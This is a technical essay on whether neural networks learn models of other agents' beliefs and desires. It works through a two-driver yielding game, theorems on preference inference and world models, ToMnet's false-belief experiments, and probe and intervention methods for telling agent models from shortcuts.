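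2. A three-layer network can approximate any such smooth function.
3. If no three-layer network correlates noticeably with the target, then no weight's effect on the output does either.
4. The gradient is therefore tiny, and after a moderate number of steps the network has barely moved.

The theorem applies to a narrow setting. The inputs are spread uniformly over a cube with a fixed number of dimensions, the loss is a standard one for two-way classification, and every training step uses the exact gradient over all possible inputs. The deep network must have smooth activation functions, which excludes max(z, 0), and the three-layer networks in the comparison may be enormously wide. The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent, and Malach and colleagues say Abbe and Sandon's result would make it difficult to extend.

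Depth can still be useful under the theorem, because a three-layer network has to capture only a small part of the target, and a deeper one may then learn the rest. A rule for predicting an agent is therefore much easier to learn if crude versions of it already predict some of the agent's behavior. A driver's braking is probably an example, since the distance to the car ahead helps predict it even before the network has learned anything about what the driver has seen.

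### Why networks often succeed anyway

Neural networks would be of little use if targets were typically like parity. The usual reply is that real targets have structure, and that networks favour functions with that kind of structure. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. They set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far the list of its 128 outputs could be compressed. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

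*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, a 2018 paper, had already found such a bias in a smaller network. Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by choosing the starting weights from a narrower or wider range. They trained both versions of the network on 64 cases and tested them on the other 64. The version with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

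Even in the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That bias was still too weak for the network to generalise well, because the number of functions doubles with each additional unit of complexity and the bias has to cancel this growth. The bias in the other version was strong enough to do so.

It is unclear how widely this explanation applies. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of such accounts, points out that classical learning theory had a proof linking simplicity to generalisation, while the newer accounts have none. It also describes work suggesting that the bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for learning from tables of data. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) discusses the suggestion that the problems people care about tend to have a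 simple mathematical form because the laws of physics do. Whether human behaviour is simple in the relevant sense is an open question. A short description in words is not enough to make a function simple in that sense, since parity has one.

### Many minds behind one behaviour

Suppose that training succeeds completely and a network gives the right probability for every action after every possible history. Because the loss has a unique minimum, no other function achieves as low a loss. But this does not determine which beliefs and desires lie behind the behaviour.

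Sally walks to the basket. She may want the marble and think it is there, or she may want to avoid the marble and think it is in the box. Further observation can show which is true. After a friend tells her that the marble is in the box, she will go to the box if she wants the marble and to the basket if she wants to avoid it. But observation cannot distinguish a Sally who wants the marble and chooses sensibly from one who wants to avoid it and always chooses whatever serves her wishes worst, because the two behave the same way in every situation.

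Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that connects wishes to actions, including false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

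| Planner | Reward function | Sally according to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's actual reasoning, with its errors | High for getting the marble | Wants the marble |
| Outputs the policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what she does |
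| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Dislikes everything she does and does it for that reason |
| Sally's actual reasoning, applied to the reverse of the reward it receives | Low for getting the marble | Wants to avoid the marble and always fails |

More observations of behaviour cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. All five pairs predict Sally's behaviour perfectly, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to help her. A machine that maximised the reward function in the last row would keep the marble away from her.

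Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest pair, fails. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Every compatible pair generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table. These are therefore almost as simple as a compatible pair can be.
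3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally complex.
4. The true pair is considerably more complex than the policy alone.

The first three steps are proofs that assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture. They point out that the true pair would have to specify every human bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for inferring desires from behaviour.

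These considerations do not establish the conjecture. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, if the policy is complex for the same reasons. For example, a program that computes the first million digits of π from a formula can also print the formula with almost no extra code, although the digits and the formula together contain more information than the digits alone. Similarly, the shortest program for Sally's behaviour might work by representing what she wants and believes. But this objection does not affect the third step, because the true pair and its reverse would still differ by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language can easily change their lengths by that much.

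The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured also cannot determine which pair of beliefs and desires a network learns. It favours some input-output functions over others, but every pair compatible with the behaviour produces the same function. If a network trained on behaviour separates what Sally wants from what she believes, the reason must lie in how it computes its predictions.

### Built-in assumptions and richer data

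People constantly attribute desires to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, the assumption that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which rules out a Sally who always defeats her own purposes.

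Under this assumption, a mistake that someone makes repeatedly looks like a preference. For example, a student who puts off revising every evening would appear to prefer not to revise. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, in which a learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to an agent with systematic errors. They also propose using people's judgements of each other's irrationality. However, these judgements vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

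Richer data might also make it possible to avoid the impossibility result, which concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Asking Sally what she wants would not help, because her answer is behaviour too. Measurements of her brain would go beyond behaviour, and could reveal a record that changes when she sees the marble move and that guides where she looks. Such a record would be evidence against the hypothesis that she acts by rote.

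In a comment on a post by Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would be enough. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of that model. Such a rule would be an assumption, but it could be a much weaker one than assuming that people are nearly rational. For example, the rule could treat a state as a belief if it tracks what a person has seen and guides what they do.

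## When does a training objective reward a model of other agents?

A game with two types of driver shows when tracking another agent improves a training objective, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### What it is worth to know an agent's type

Two cars meet repeatedly where a road narrows to one lane. A network controls one car and chooses in each round whether to go or wait. Going earns a reward of +1 if the other driver yields and −2 if not, and waiting earns 0. A driver of type Y yields with probability 0.9 and a driver of type N with probability 0.2, whatever the network does. Both types are equally common. A driver's type never changes and is not part of the network's input.

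If the driver yields with probability p, going is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

on average. That is 0.7 against type Y and −1.4 against type N. A network that knows nothing about the driver faces p = 0.55, for which going is worth −0.35, so its best policy is to wait every time and earn 0. A network that knew the type would go against Y and wait against N. It would earn 0.7 in half of its encounters, or 0.35 a round, and no model of the driver's type can add more than that.

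A real network has to infer the type from behaviour. Suppose it has watched each driver once before. Out of 100 drivers, 55 yielded, made up of 45 of type Y and 10 of type N. If the network goes when it meets these 55, it gains 45 × 0.7 − 10 × 1.4 = 17.5. Of the 45 drivers who refused, 40 are of type N, so the network should wait for all 45. One past observation is worth 17.5/100 = 0.175 a round, half the value of knowing the type. Ten observations are worth 0.345 a round.

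To use a longer history, the network can keep a single running number, like the score for the copier and the contrarian. This number is the log odds that the driver is type Y, and it starts at 0. Each yield adds ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 and each refusal adds ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, regardless of order. Going is the better choice when the probability of type Y exceeds 2/3, which happens when the running number exceeds ln 2, or 0.69.

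| Observed so far | Running number | Probability of type Y | Probability of yielding next | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Wait |
| Yield | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Go |
| Yield, refusal | −0.58 | 0.36 | 0.45 | Wait |
| Yield, refusal, yield | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Go |

So far the network has been able to watch the driver without losing reward. Suppose instead that it can find out what the driver does only by going. The first try loses 0.35 on average. In an encounter of two rounds, the second round recovers only 0.175 of this, so the network should never go. In an encounter of three rounds, going in the first round and continuing only as long as the driver yields earns about 0.08 in total. An objective that counts only the current round's reward would never give a reason for the first try, however long the encounter.

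### What reward pays for and what prediction pays for

Small changes to the game can make it useless to know the driver's type. If every driver is of type Y, the network should always go, and a record of past rounds can't improve on that. Knowing the type is also useless when both types are present if the penalty for a refusal is only 0.1. Going then has an expected payoff of 0.89 against Y and 0.12 against N, so it is the best action against both, even though the drivers differ as much as before.

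A network trained to predict the driver would still benefit from information about the driver's type. Prediction is usually trained with the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to what happened, measured in bits. A predictor that ignores the type does best by always giving yielding a probability of 0.55, and its average loss is 0.993 bits. A predictor that is given the type assigns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the type, and its average loss is 0.595 bits. The type therefore reduces the loss by about 0.40 bits per prediction, whatever the payoffs are. A single past observation of the driver already reduces it by 0.18 bits.

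| Version of the game | Best against Y | Best against N | Value of the type for reward | Value of the type for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Go | Wait | 0.35 | 0.40 bits |
| Every driver is of type Y | Go | – | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal costs 0.1 | Go | Go | 0 | 0.40 bits |
| A refusal costs 20 | Wait | Wait | 0 | 0.40 bits |
| Type N yields with probability 0.8 | Go | Go | 0 | 0.01 bits |

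The general rule behind the reward column is short. Let Q(a, θ) be the average reward of action a against type θ, and P(θ) the share of agents of that type. The value of knowing the type is

Σ P(θ) max Q(a, θ) − max Σ P(θ) Q(a, θ),

where each maximum is over the actions. The first term lets the network choose a separate action for each type, and the second makes it choose one action for all of them. A single action can never do better against a type than the best action against that type, so the difference is never negative. It is zero exactly when some action is best against every type. Reward therefore pays only for differences between agents that change the best action.

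For prediction, the corresponding quantity is the loss of the best single forecast minus the average loss when each type gets its own best forecast. It is zero only if all types behave alike. A prediction objective rewards modeling any predictable difference between types, even one that no decision depends on.

Knowing the driver's type may lower the log loss only slightly, though, because the loss is an average over everything the network has to predict. If only one prediction in a thousand concerns yielding, this knowledge lowers the average by 0.0004 bits. A reward objective can weight the same rare event heavily if the penalty for it is large enough. Neither kind of objective always gives the stronger incentive to track other agents.

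Training on reward becomes more like training on prediction when the penalty for a refusal varies. If the penalty is c, going is the better choice when p > c/(1 + c). A network that always faces c = 2 only has to distinguish whether p is above or below 2/3. If c changes from round to round and the network can see it, the network has to determine where p lies relative to many thresholds. Against a driver of type Y it should go whenever c is below 9, and against type N only when c is below 0.25. An observer who saw its choice at every possible penalty could work out p exactly, although nobody had trained the network to state a probability.

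### Why a good predictor has to infer types

A network trained by prediction sees what each driver does but receives no labels for the drivers' types. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), explains why such a network should still learn to behave as if it kept the running number. The setting is called meta-learning because the network learns, over many short episodes, how to adapt within each one.

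1. The training program resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. It draws an agent at random from a population.
3. The network predicts each of the agent's actions from the ones before, and its log loss accumulates.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the total, and the program draws another agent.

Suppose the program draws 1,000 drivers. About 550 yield in the first round (450 of type Y and 100 of type N), and about 425 of those yield again (405 and 20). After one yield, the forecast with the lowest log loss is the observed frequency, 425/550 = 0.77, which is also what Bayes' rule gives in the table above. Most drivers who yield once are type Y, and a network that matches the observed frequencies has taken this into account.

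The same reasoning works for any population. The log loss is lowest when the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence of actions equals that sequence's frequency in the mixture of all agents. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one then gives the next prediction:

P(next action | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(next action | θ, past).

The predictor with the lowest possible loss averages the forecasts for each type of agent, weighting each forecast by that type's probability given the past. A network that reaches this loss must make the same predictions on every past that can occur, whether or not its designer thought about types. It adapts to a new agent by changing its memory, while the network weights stay fixed.

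*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) makes this result conditional on the network being able to represent the ideal predictor and on training finding it. The network also needs a memory, because it can't use the latest observation alone to tell a driver who yielded nine times out of ten from one who yielded two times out of ten.

Ortega and colleagues tried this on coins with an unknown bias, a problem mathematically equivalent to the yielding game with a continuous range of types. The ideal predictor needs to store only the counts of heads and tails, so its possible states form a grid. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled this grid.

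*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a more thorough test, using ten prediction tasks and four reward tasks for which the best possible behaviour can be calculated. The reward tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted twenty steps, and the researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task. In both kinds of task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents. For the bandits, however, the comparison counted only differences that reduced reward, because several policies can be equally good. It would not have detected a network's failure to learn something irrelevant to its choices.

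Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with those of the ideal agents. They trained a second network to translate memory states from one to the other and checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating from the trained network to the ideal agent worked very well. The reverse direction sometimes failed, probably because the trained networks remembered more than they needed, which the objective does not penalize. For example, a network might be in a different state after heads, tails, heads than after tails, heads, heads, although the ideal agent's state is the same after both.

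In the comparison's bandit tasks, the ideal agent's states could often be recovered about as well from *untrained* networks as from trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to retain its whole input history in its activity, and that history contains all the evidence about the type. Finding information about a hidden trait in a network therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

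*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that later experiments found near-ideal prediction in transformers as well. But these experiments have used tasks with simple statistics, chosen because the right answer is known. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or training may not converge to it, and that it is unclear what kind of imperfect solution would result.

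Even a perfect learner is ideal only for the population it trained on. If nine in ten training drivers are of type Y, the running number starts at +2.20 instead of 0, and the network should go at once when it meets a stranger. Its predictions can be very poor for agents from outside that population, such as a driver who strictly alternates between yielding and refusing. Each pair of rounds changes the running number by 1.50 − 2.08 = −0.58, so a predictor trained on types Y and N assigns a rising probability to type N. Its predicted probability of a yield settles at 0.2, even though the driver's next move is completely predictable.

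### The world-model theorem

The yielding game has only one decision and two types, but many researchers want to know whether any sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its surroundings work, including other agents. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes, under strong assumptions, only that the best controller does not act at random. A controller that always takes the same action meets that condition, so the theorem does not prove that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it, though it is often quoted as doing so.

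Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They make the following assumptions.

- The world has finitely many states, the agent has at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The transition probabilities do not change over time.
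- The agent observes the state completely and does not act at random.
- The agent accepts goals, which are sequences of up to n sub-goals or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The number n is the depth of the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

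√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.9, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.042. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.06. So even a poor agent must encode accurate probabilities if it achieves a fixed fraction of the possible success on very long goals.

The proof infers the driver's probability of yielding from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the agent is asked to meet a driver 100 times and bring about one of two outcomes: the driver yields at most r times, or more than r times. Its first action must commit it to one of them. The second outcome is more likely when r is small, and the first when r is large. A perfect agent switches at r = 90 if the driver yields with probability 0.9, and at r = 20 if the probability is 0.2, so the switching point reveals the probability. Varying the penalty for a refusal has the same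 effect, but changes the payoffs instead of the goals. The proof requires competence only at a small family of either-or goals like these, not at every possible goal.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered world model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

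Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern the state immediately after its next action, it can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so no method could extract them. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, just as a network that always faces the same payoffs in the yielding game needs to know only which side of 2/3 a driver is on.

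The first version of the theorem fits other agents poorly. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a driver's type is hidden. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A driver of type Y never turns into one of type N, so this holds only if new drivers keep arriving. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement of full observation and allows the agent to act at random, provided that δ is below one half.

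Cifuentes points out that the goals in this extension still refer to the hidden states. An agent can therefore be asked to bring about a state that it will never be able to recognise, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. In his proof, the best policy after the first action is to move at random, which works because the agent has unlimited time. He notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world at all. This last case applies to most agents that deal with people, because training usually rewards observable results, such as a crossing without a collision.

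### From what others do to what they believe

A world model in this sense covers what other agents do. Suppose some type N drivers have not seen the other car, while the rest have seen it but are in a hurry, and both groups yield with probability 0.2. If nothing the network can do or observe distinguishes the two groups, they have identical transition probabilities, and no objective of either kind rewards telling them apart.

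Suppose the network can also flash its headlights. After a flash, the drivers who had not seen the car yield with probability 0.9, while the hurried ones still yield with probability 0.2. The best action now depends on the kind of driver, because flashing and then going is worth 0.7 against the first kind and −1.4 against the second. Training on reward and training on prediction both favour a network that can tell the two kinds apart, for example by whether the driver is looking at a phone.

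Even so, the objective rewards only correct expectations about what follows a flash. Like the two machines that predicted Sally, a network could either store "phone, flash, yields" as one more regularity or keep a record of what the driver has seen. The record becomes the better solution only when the situations in which it helps, such as a horn or a changed traffic light, are too varied to store one by one. The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, so it can't show which solution a network has found. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't prove that the agent uses its world model, for instance to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

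They list social cognition among the abilities that a world model can support, and speculate that simple navigation tasks without other agents might explain how such abilities arose, with no need for a complex social life. But a world model learned in an environment without other agents contains no information about them. At most, it could make them easier to learn about later.

### Conditions for a reward

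Whether an objective favours an agent model depends on five things, which a designer can check before training anything.

*The agents have to vary.* The value of knowing a driver's type shrinks quickly as one type becomes rare. If 99 in 100 drivers are of type Y, a network that always goes earns 0.679 a round, and knowing every driver's type would add only 0.014.

*The network needs evidence about the type before it has to act.* If it meets a new driver every round and all drivers look alike, knowing the type would still be worth 0.35, but the network has no way to find out which type it faces.

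It also needs a memory, or an input that includes earlier rounds. If it has access to only the previous round, it can earn at most 0.175.

A training objective other than prediction rewards a model of another agent's type only if that type affects which action is best. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) found the clearest traces of a partner's abilities in networks that could decide which task the partner worked on. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) found that, in a competitive food-collecting game, predicting the opponent's destination gave no advantage where food was plentiful.

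*Finally, there must be no simpler rule that works as well.* A network that goes only if the driver yielded in both of the last two rounds earns about 0.26 a round. Keeping the full running number adds at most 0.09, and that difference is the only reward for learning to keep it. If all type N drivers drive vans, a network that waits for vans and goes when it meets any other vehicle earns the full 0.35 from the first round, and keeping track of what each driver has done adds nothing.

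## How can a model of another mind be told from a shortcut?

Waiting for vans is a shortcut, a simple rule that solves the training task without the inference the designer had in mind. Shortcuts are a problem even when a network is trained only to predict other agents.

### ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues built such a network, called ToMnet, with three parts. It used the movements of small artificial agents around an 11-by-11 grid to predict what they would do next. The grid contained walls and four coloured objects, and in most experiments each agent had a favourite object.

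1. The *character net* takes in recordings of the agent's earlier episodes and turns them into a list of numbers that describes the agent.
2. The *mental state net* takes in what the agent has done so far in the current episode and produces another list.
3. The *prediction net* takes in both lists and the current grid. It gives a probability for each of the five possible moves, a probability that the agent will end up with each object, and a map of where the agent is likely to go.

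Training reduces the combined error of all these predictions on agents drawn at random from a population. The designers named the parts for what they hoped each would represent. The second list may hold anything about the current episode that improves the predictions, because the objective doesn't require it to describe a mental state.

In one experiment, the agents were themselves neural networks trained on reward. Some were blind, some saw the 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. It inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour, and predicted that blind agents would keep walking until they hit a wall. When the researchers limited how much information the description of an agent could hold, ToMnet also split the agents without memory into two groups that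 nobody had noticed before, those that explored by keeping a wall on their left and those that kept it on their right.

The false-belief test used agents that could see and remember. They earned the most reward by reaching a star first and then their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a one in ten chance that the four objects would swap places. An agent that couldn't see the swap carried on as before, just as Sally goes back to the basket. Rabinowitz and colleagues constructed scenes in which an agent saw its favourite object and then had to walk away from it to reach the star. If a swap then moved the object from within two squares of the agent, the agent became much less likely to turn back, but a swap further away made no difference to its next move. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including every swap, and still predicted this pattern.

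ToMnet's predictions were less sharp in ordinary mazes, where it predicted that distant swaps would slightly affect agents that could not see them. After training on agents with different fields of view, it could use an agent's past behaviour to estimate how far the agent could see. Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that the results were much the same when ToMnet was trained without any swaps.

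Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write that ToMnet infers false beliefs "to a certain extent". They also cite work by Nematzadeh and colleagues finding that standard networks fail to separate appearance from reality. Ho and Griffiths suspect that a network needs some built-in assumptions about rational action.

### Distances instead of beliefs

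Aru and colleagues object that ToMnet could have made its predictions from positions and distances alone. An agent with a 5 by 5 view sees only the squares within two squares of it in each direction. It therefore misses a swap exactly when the swap happens more than two squares away, so a network that uses this distance doesn't need to represent what the agent believes.

ToMnet's result after training without swaps shows that it had not just memorised how agents react to them. But it could have learned a distance rule from ordinary episodes, in which distant objects that an agent has not seen cannot affect its next move. A rule that objects matter less the farther away they are would produce the blurred boundary, but so would a rough estimate of how far the agent can see. The results for agents with different fields of view are harder to explain with a distance rule, because no single distance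 works for all of them. ToMnet had to infer something about each agent, but it could have inferred a distance rather than a belief.

Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for several well-known tasks.

| Task | Inference that the researchers expected | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an agent in a simulated false-belief test | What the agent believes | Positions and distances |
| Take food only if a dominant agent cannot see it | What the dominant agent sees | Positions, and the direction the dominant agent faces |
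| Cooperate or defect in a repeated game | What the other player's policy is | Repeat the other player's last move |
| Cover three landmarks with three agents | Which landmark each of the others is heading for | Starting positions |
| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | What the other players believe about one's own beliefs | Statistical regularities in the game |

They state explicitly that they are not claiming that the networks used these shortcuts, only that they might have.

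The food task comes from *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), which based it on studies in which a subordinate chimpanzee obtained more food when a dominant one could not see some of it. A network controlled the subordinate agent on a grid. The agent lost 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent could see, gained 1,000 for eating food hidden from the dominant agent, and lost 0.1 at every time step. After 20 million steps of training, the best network took the food in 93.4 per cent of the cases in which it should have, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the others.

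The grid had no obstacles, and the dominant agent saw everything in the half of the grid in front of it. If it stood in column 5 and faced east, it could see food in column 8 but not in column 3. If it faced west, the reverse was true. So the network needed only one comparison of positions for each of the four directions. Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable, because in this world the dominant agent sees the food exactly when the food is in front of it. Seeing the food and facing it differ only if something blocks the view, as in the original chimpanzee studies. With a wall between the dominant agent and the food, the comparison would still classify the food as seen, even though the agent could not see it.

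Labash and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the fact that the chimpanzees had not practised the task. Psychologists call the ability to judge what someone else sees level 1 perspective taking, so Labash and colleagues propose "level 0" for agents that show the same behaviour only after extensive training on the task.

Their experiment also shows that an agent can score low even if it correctly judges what another agent sees. A network that only had to judge whether the food was visible learned much faster from a map-like view than from the agent's own viewpoint. But when the network also had to walk to the food, only agents that saw and moved relative to their own position did well. An agent that leaves safe food uneaten may therefore have judged correctly what the dominant agent sees but failed to steer to the food.

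### Apes, infants and adults

According to Aru and colleagues, no task unequivocally requires theory of mind, even if researchers would solve it by thinking about minds. The Sally-Anne test samples an ability that children develop elsewhere, whereas a network trained on the test can learn any strategy that passes it. Aru and colleagues recommend training in open-ended environments with many different tasks, such as XLand, a large collection of cooperative and competitive games. But they say nobody knows whether agents trained in XLand have theory of mind, and they expect that it would also require suitable built-in biases.

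Psychologists have had the same argument about animals and infants. As soon as researchers reported that chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see, others asked whether simpler cues could explain the behaviour. Researchers still dispute whether infants' eye movements show that infants understand false beliefs.

Adults don't always reason about other minds. Aru and colleagues concede that adults rely on automatic responses, general knowledge and rules of thumb when they are busy with another task. Some psychologists think people have a fast, inflexible system for such cases and a flexible one that develops later. If so, a network that uses shortcuts may resemble people in some of what they do, but it would differ from them when they can switch to explicit reasoning and it can't.

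### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine answers as an intelligent person would, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

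The machine is a vast version of the stored table for the Sally-Anne story. No series of questions within its length limit could reveal that it uses a table, because it has a sensible answer to all of them. In practice, it would need too much storage to build, as would the full table for the fifty-round game. But a compact shortcut needs very little storage, so a real network may still be using one.

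*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Functionalists instead hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states such as desires, and what it leads to. They can agree with Block about the machine, since a row in a table does not combine with anything. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block writes that functionalists find behaviourism guilty of "liberalism", which means attributing minds to things that have none. He makes the same charge against functionalism, using the example of a nation whose citizens exchange radio signals in the pattern of a working brain.

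Researchers can find out whether a network has an agent model without settling this dispute. Experiments can show what information a network holds about another agent and whether the network uses that information, even if nobody can say whether it understands the agent.

### Tests from the outside

The simplest test is to present unfamiliar agents. ToMnet's 120 test agents were new to it, but they came from the same training procedure as the others and differed only in their random seeds. Its success shows that it had not memorised individual agents, but a distance rule would work equally well for new agents of the same kind. A better test uses cases in which the shortcut and a model of the agent's mind give different predictions. For ToMnet, this could be an agent that sees far ahead but nothing behind it.

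Passing such a test rules out only one shortcut. A network that fails might still keep track of what agents believe, but not have learned that some agents cannot see behind them.

Replacing the partner midway through an episode tests whether the network keeps a record of the partner's past. Suppose that, in the yielding game, a driver of type Y yields five times and then a driver of type N secretly takes over and refuses every time. After the five yields, the log odds that the driver is type Y are 5 × 1.50 = 7.5, and each refusal lowers them by 2.08. A network that tracks these log odds and goes while they exceed 0.69 starts waiting only after the fourth refusal, or after the seventh if there were ten yields. A network that goes only if the driver yielded in both of the last two rounds starts waiting after one refusal in either case.

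A delay that grows with the length of the history is evidence of an accumulated record. But a network trained with partners who often changed would benefit from forgetting sooner, so a short delay doesn't prove that it keeps no record. The test also doesn't show whether the record represents something like a driver's character or just a tally of outcomes.

### Tests from the inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations. The researcher records the activations h₁, h₂, … in many situations and labels each situation, for instance by whether the dominant agent sees the food. The probe then learns weights v₁, v₂, … and a constant b so that

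v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + b

is positive when the label is "yes" and negative when it is "no". Its accuracy on new situations measures how well a simple weighted sum can recover the information.

A probe's accuracy means little without controls. One useful control is to probe an untrained network of the same design, as in the bandit experiments. Another is to probe the raw input. A third is to train the probe on arbitrary labels, to check that it isn't powerful enough to learn any labels it is given.

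Labash and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of their networks, starting with the raw input. In three of their four types of agent, the probe could reliably predict whether the dominant agent saw the food. Accuracy rose through the layers and peaked around the last convolutional layer and the memory layer. The raw input contains all the necessary information, but a weighted sum of it can't give the answer, because whether food to the east is visible depends on which way the dominant agent faces. The increase in accuracy suggests that the network combines direction and position.

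But the probe can't show that the network represents what the dominant agent *sees*. When there are no obstacles, the labels "sees the food" and "has the food in front of it" always match, so a probe trained on one is also a probe for the other, and the researcher chooses which name to use.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Rabinowitz and colleagues, for example, trained agents to report where they believed each object to be, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. ToMnet learned to predict false beliefs more often for agents with a narrow field of view. However, the reports had no effect on what the agents did. They were a readout from the same internal state that guided the agents' moves, and a good readout does not establish which parts of that state the moves depend on.

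Finding out whether a network uses information requires intervening on its activations and observing the effect on its output. Aru and colleagues recommend using a probe to locate a component that seems responsible for some aspect of theory of mind, then removing it. If the network still solves the task, it didn't need that component. If it fails, the component was necessary, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to theory of mind. Removing other components of the same size helps check this.

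A more specific intervention reverses a single piece of information. If the probe's weights form a list v of length 1 and b is zero, the researcher can replace the activations h with

h′ = h − 2(v · h)v.

The probe's reading then changes from v · h to −v · h, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. In a network that predicts where Sally will look, this could change "Sally did not see the marble move" to "Sally saw it move". If the network uses this information as a record of what she has seen, its prediction should switch from the basket to the box, while predictions that don't depend on it should stay the same. If the prediction doesn't switch, the result is less informative, because the network may store the same information in several places. The edited activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, which makes its response hard to interpret.

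Rabinowitz and colleagues intervened more crudely on ToMnet in the experiment with blind and sighted agents. They shuffled the lists of numbers within a batch, so that the prediction net received another agent's list. The losses below are for predicting the next move of agents that were not used in ToMnet's training.

| Version of ToMnet | Loss |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 0.73 |
| Built without the character net and the mental state net | 1.12 |
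| Complete, with mental state lists shuffled | 1.20 |
| Complete, with character lists shuffled | 1.69 |

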